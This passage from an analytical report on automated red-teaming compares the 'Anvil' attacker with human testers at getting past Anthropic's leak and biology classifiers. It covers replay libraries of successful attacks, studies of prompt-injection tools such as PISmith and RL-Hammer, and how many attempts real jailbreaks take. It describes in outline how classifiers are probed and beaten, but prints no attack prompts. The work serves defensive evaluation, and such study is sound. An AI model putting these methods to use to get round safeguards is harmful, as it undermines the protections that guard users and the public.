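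In the leak tests, by contrast, the worst leaks Anvil found were about as severe as the worst that people found, so its advantage was speed. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, and the human experts found theirs after about 102,200, or 235 times as many. That ratio depends on a single first success on each side, and luck can change either one a great deal. By 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 tasks, which is a steadier comparison.

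People still found kinds of attack that Anvil didn't. Anthropic took samples of the biology attacks from both sides and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies:

| Who found the strategy | Number of strategies |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
| Only Anvil | 6 |

People therefore found 48 of the 54 strategies and Anvil found 36. Anvil usually carried out the 30 shared strategies better, with a higher average score on 21 of them. The median score was 0.65 for the strategies only Anvil found and 0.38 for those only people found. A developer who replaced its human testers with Anvil would get more severe findings but would miss a third of the known strategies. These counts depend on how finely Claude divided the strategies, and an attack missing from one side's sample may have been in its full record.

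The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many strategies neither side found. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Here the estimate is:

total strategies ≈ (found by people × found by Anvil) ÷ found by both = (48 × 36) ÷ 30 ≈ 58

That would leave about four undiscovered. But the formula assumes that every strategy is equally easy to find and that the two sides search independently. In practice, both are likely to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

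### A library of attacks that worked

A full Anvil evaluation of the leak safeguards takes about a day, which is slow for researchers who want to test each change to a classifier. Anthropic therefore built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had already worked. This combines static replay with live search, because the starting strategy is fixed but Anvil can keep sending requests. Using the library cut the evaluation to about three hours and ranked the safeguard versions in the same order of strength. Anthropic used this method to get the request counts for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

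Those counts leave out the work of discovering the strategies. This is realistic for an attacker who copies a known technique, but it underestimates the effort for someone starting from nothing.

The library also becomes less useful as the safeguards improve, because it contains only strategies that beat some earlier version. Suppose a new classifier blocks the strategies behind 70 of the 79 sessions but introduces a weakness that nobody has tried yet. Testing against the library would show a large improvement, while a fresh search might find the new weakness within an hour. Pure replay has the same problem to a greater degree, because its miss rate is already 0.4%, which leaves almost no room to show that the next version is better.

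Developers who use a library to choose between classifiers can also end up tuning them to it, even if they never train on the stored attacks. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, ran a small experiment partly inspired by Anvil. They had a GPT model repeatedly retrain an open model whose refusals had been removed, checking its progress on 338 questions. They then tested the result on 337 held-out questions, with a language model judging each answer three times. Before the retraining, 470 of the 663 judgements on harmful requests found harmful help. Afterwards, 1 did. But wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 25 of 348 judgements, an increase of seven percentage points, which exceeded the five-point limit that Skye and Eam had set.

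Both sets of questions came from the same two public benchmarks, so attacks from a different source would have been a harder test. Skye and Eam argue that evaluations should be genuinely different from the techniques used in training. For a library like Anthropic's, that would mean withholding some sessions from the people who develop the classifiers and regularly adding strategies from new searches and human testers. An occasional full-length run would show whether the library still ranks the safeguards correctly.

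### Many successes, few weaknesses

A large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes how researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities tested this. They used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

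| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which the tool succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest success rate of a new attack after retraining | 47.5% | 27.5% |

PISmith looked twice as effective at attacking, but the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack. The last row is based on only 40 tasks, with 19 successes against 11. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. The researchers also picked tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the original model. However, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried, so luck is a less convincing explanation.

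The researchers attributed at least part of the result to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools include checks that reward variety, but these measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could satisfy its check with trivial changes to the text. By the researchers' own measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early in training. The question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 had also repeated itself, as had the GRPO attackers.

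A tester can make the repetition visible by sorting successes by technique. One useful summary is the *effective number* of techniques:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared share of each technique)

If 970 of 1,000 successful attacks use one technique and three other techniques account for ten each, the effective number of techniques is about 1.06. Forty successful attacks spread evenly over eight techniques have an effective number of 8, and a developer would probably learn more from them. The effective number still depends on how someone decides which attacks count as the same technique.

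The researchers also built a system called PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Stock attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that kept revising their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. After the training, Qwen3-4B completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks (64.95%, up from 61.86%), so it didn't become safer by completing fewer of them. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the training, these results don't show how much of the gain came from more varied attacks.

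### A worst case or a lower bound?

Some people see a high adaptive success rate as a worst case that few real attackers will reach. Anvil has several advantages over an outsider. It can probe the classifier's scores, which ordinary customers presumably can't see. It also runs on a Claude model with its safeguards switched off. When Anthropic switched them on, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, usually at the first request, so an outsider would probably need a different model to write the attacks.

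Real attackers also seem to have used Anthropic's less powerful models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and they used a Fable- or Mythos-class model in only one case, which involved illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). This is limited evidence that the strongest models' safeguards deter people, because the public had no access to Fable 5 for part of that period and the cases are a selection of the most notable ones that Anthropic detected.

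Skilled attackers may also be getting rarer. In 2024, in the first red teaming contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacking today's agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in an interview that fewer people are both able and willing to do it (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). But he also thought an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

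The success rate depends on who counts as an attacker. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the public demo of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had 339 participants and that four teams earned rewards. That is a success rate of 1.2%, but it falls to 0.03% if everyone who tried the demo is counted.

The opposing view is that an adaptive rate is a lower bound, because a better attacker would succeed more often. Anvil's results are good evidence for this. On 124 cyber tasks, Anthropic's previous automated attacker succeeded on 75 (60%), while Anvil succeeded on 118 (95%) with a similar attack budget. Taking the older rate as the worst case would have been wrong by 35 percentage points. Anvil also tends to succeed more often when a more capable Claude model runs it, so its current results are unlikely to be the limit.

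Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found more sophisticated weaknesses when they had deeper access, including to safeguard prototypes and unprotected versions of the models. An earlier version of the safety roadmap warned that Anthropic might have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its bug bounties could simulate, such as state-sponsored groups with large teams. Such a group could also combine automated search with the 18 strategies that only people found.

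These two views are compatible. An adaptive rate can be far above what a typical attacker achieves and still be below what the best attacker could achieve. To predict a live rate, a developer also needs to know how persistent attackers are:

share of attackers who succeed = sum over k of (share who make k attempts × success rate by attempt k)

VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with added safeguards. The share of real attackers who succeed would therefore depend on how many times they try. At the rates without the added safeguards, about 21% would succeed if 95% tried once and 5% tried 200 times. If half tried once and half tried 200 times, about 48% would succeed. This calculation assumes that real attacks are as good as the ones in the test, which is usually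 the hardest thing to find out.

Safeguards can also increase the number of messages an attack takes without lowering the final success rate. Most of the cyber tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages with the target's safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. The extra messages could stop someone who needs thousands of successes, such as a company that wants to train a model on leaked reasoning, but they give much less protection against a well-funded attacker who needs to succeed only once.
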